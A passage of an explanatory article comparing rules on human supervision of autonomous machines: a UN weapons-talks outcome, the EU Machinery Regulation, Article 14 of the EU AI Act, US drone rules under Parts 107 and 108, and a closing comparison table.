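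The states agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so the experts could write detailed rules on supervision that no country has to follow.

The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", since the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both reactions are understandable, because the group must now produce a text, but Russia or the United States can still prevent it from becoming binding.

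Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. A group of them could negotiate a treaty without requiring consensus, but it would bind only the states that joined. If Russia and the United States stayed out, the treaty would not directly restrict two of the main developers.

### Supervising mobile machines in the European Union

The European Union has a more specific rule for civilian robots. Its Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as self-driving warehouse carts and farm robots, which can travel and work without an operator's constant involvement.

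Where relevant, the manufacturer must give an autonomous machine a supervisory function, which lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts from the machine and send it a few commands. The supervisor does not have to watch all the time, so one person can look after several machines.

The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of where the machine is and what it is doing, and a warning of any present or imminent danger that requires intervention. The supervisory function may only let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state. Before giving these commands, the supervisor must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras, so that someone in an office doesn't restart a cart while a worker is freeing its wheel.

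The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active. If a warehouse runs all its carts through one server, a failure of that server could stop the whole fleet, so the warehouse needs a backup.

As with any supervision by exception, a cart will not warn anyone about a danger it fails to recognise. The regulation deals with this partly through other safety requirements, which apply whether or not a supervisor is watching.

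### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Some robots may also come under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. Under the 2024 text, AI in a machine is high-risk if it performs a safety function and the machine needs an independent safety assessment. This could include software that keeps a robot from hitting people, but not the software that chooses which shelf it visits first.

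The developer must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice problems, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

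Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement for a law. Skitka's experiment showed that awareness is a weak safeguard.

If software remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features, the act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

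The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers also discussed leaving machinery to the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers should check the current text.

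The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An armed military drone is therefore exempt from Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If a company sold the drone's software to a fire service, that use would not be exempt, but Article 14 would apply only if the software met the act's definition of high-risk.

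### Flying drones beyond the pilot's sight

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations sets the basic rules for drones under 55 pounds (25 kg). The pilot, or an observer working with the pilot, must be able to see the drone throughout the flight without binoculars. One person may not fly several drones at once. The pilot must also make sure that losing control of the drone for any reason, including a lost link, will not create an undue hazard.

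The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the line-of-sight rule for a drone flight, such as an inspection of a long pipeline, if the operator shows that the flight will be safe. It can't grant this waiver to a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies have instead had to obtain an air carrier certificate, as a small airline would, along with exemptions from rules written for aircraft with pilots on board. The conditions of each approval determine how many drones a person may supervise.

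In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. The drones would fly mostly by themselves. Each company would name an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. A delivery company with a simple permit could have up to 100 drones in use. A larger company would need a certificate, and the FAA would oversee it more closely.

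The proposal would replace case-by-case permission with standing rules, but it has no legal force until the FAA's final version takes effect. A presidential order called for that final version by early 2026, so operators should check the current regulations before planning such flights.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules. The Senate draft was not law when the negotiated bill came out on 8 December 2026.

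| Rule | Who must supervise | What they must be able to stop | What happens if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive: autonomous weapons in general | Nobody has to watch each attack; commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate judgment | The system's functions, by a clear procedure | The weapon may continue within its set limits; beyond them, it must stop or get new input |
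| US directive: operator-supervised weapons | An operator | An engagement, before it causes unacceptable damage | The weapon no longer fits the category, and may need senior review |
| Senate committee's draft, June 2026 | Human operators | The weapon's actions | Fail-safe mechanisms must make manual control possible |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | A remote supervisor, who need not watch constantly | The machine's movement and work | The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive |
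| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024 text) | Trained people chosen by the organisation using the system | The system, by a stop button or similar procedure | The system does not comply with the act |
| US Part 107 for small drones | A pilot who can see the drone, or whose observer can | The flight | The drone must not create an undue hazard; flying out of sight needs special permission |

These rules require a European warehouse cart to stop when its supervision fails, but allow an American autonomous weapon to continue its attack. One reason is that a cart can usually stop without hurting anyone, whereas an air-defence weapon that stops may let a missile through. That reason does not apply to a drone searching for targets on its own, because it could usually break off its attack and fly home.
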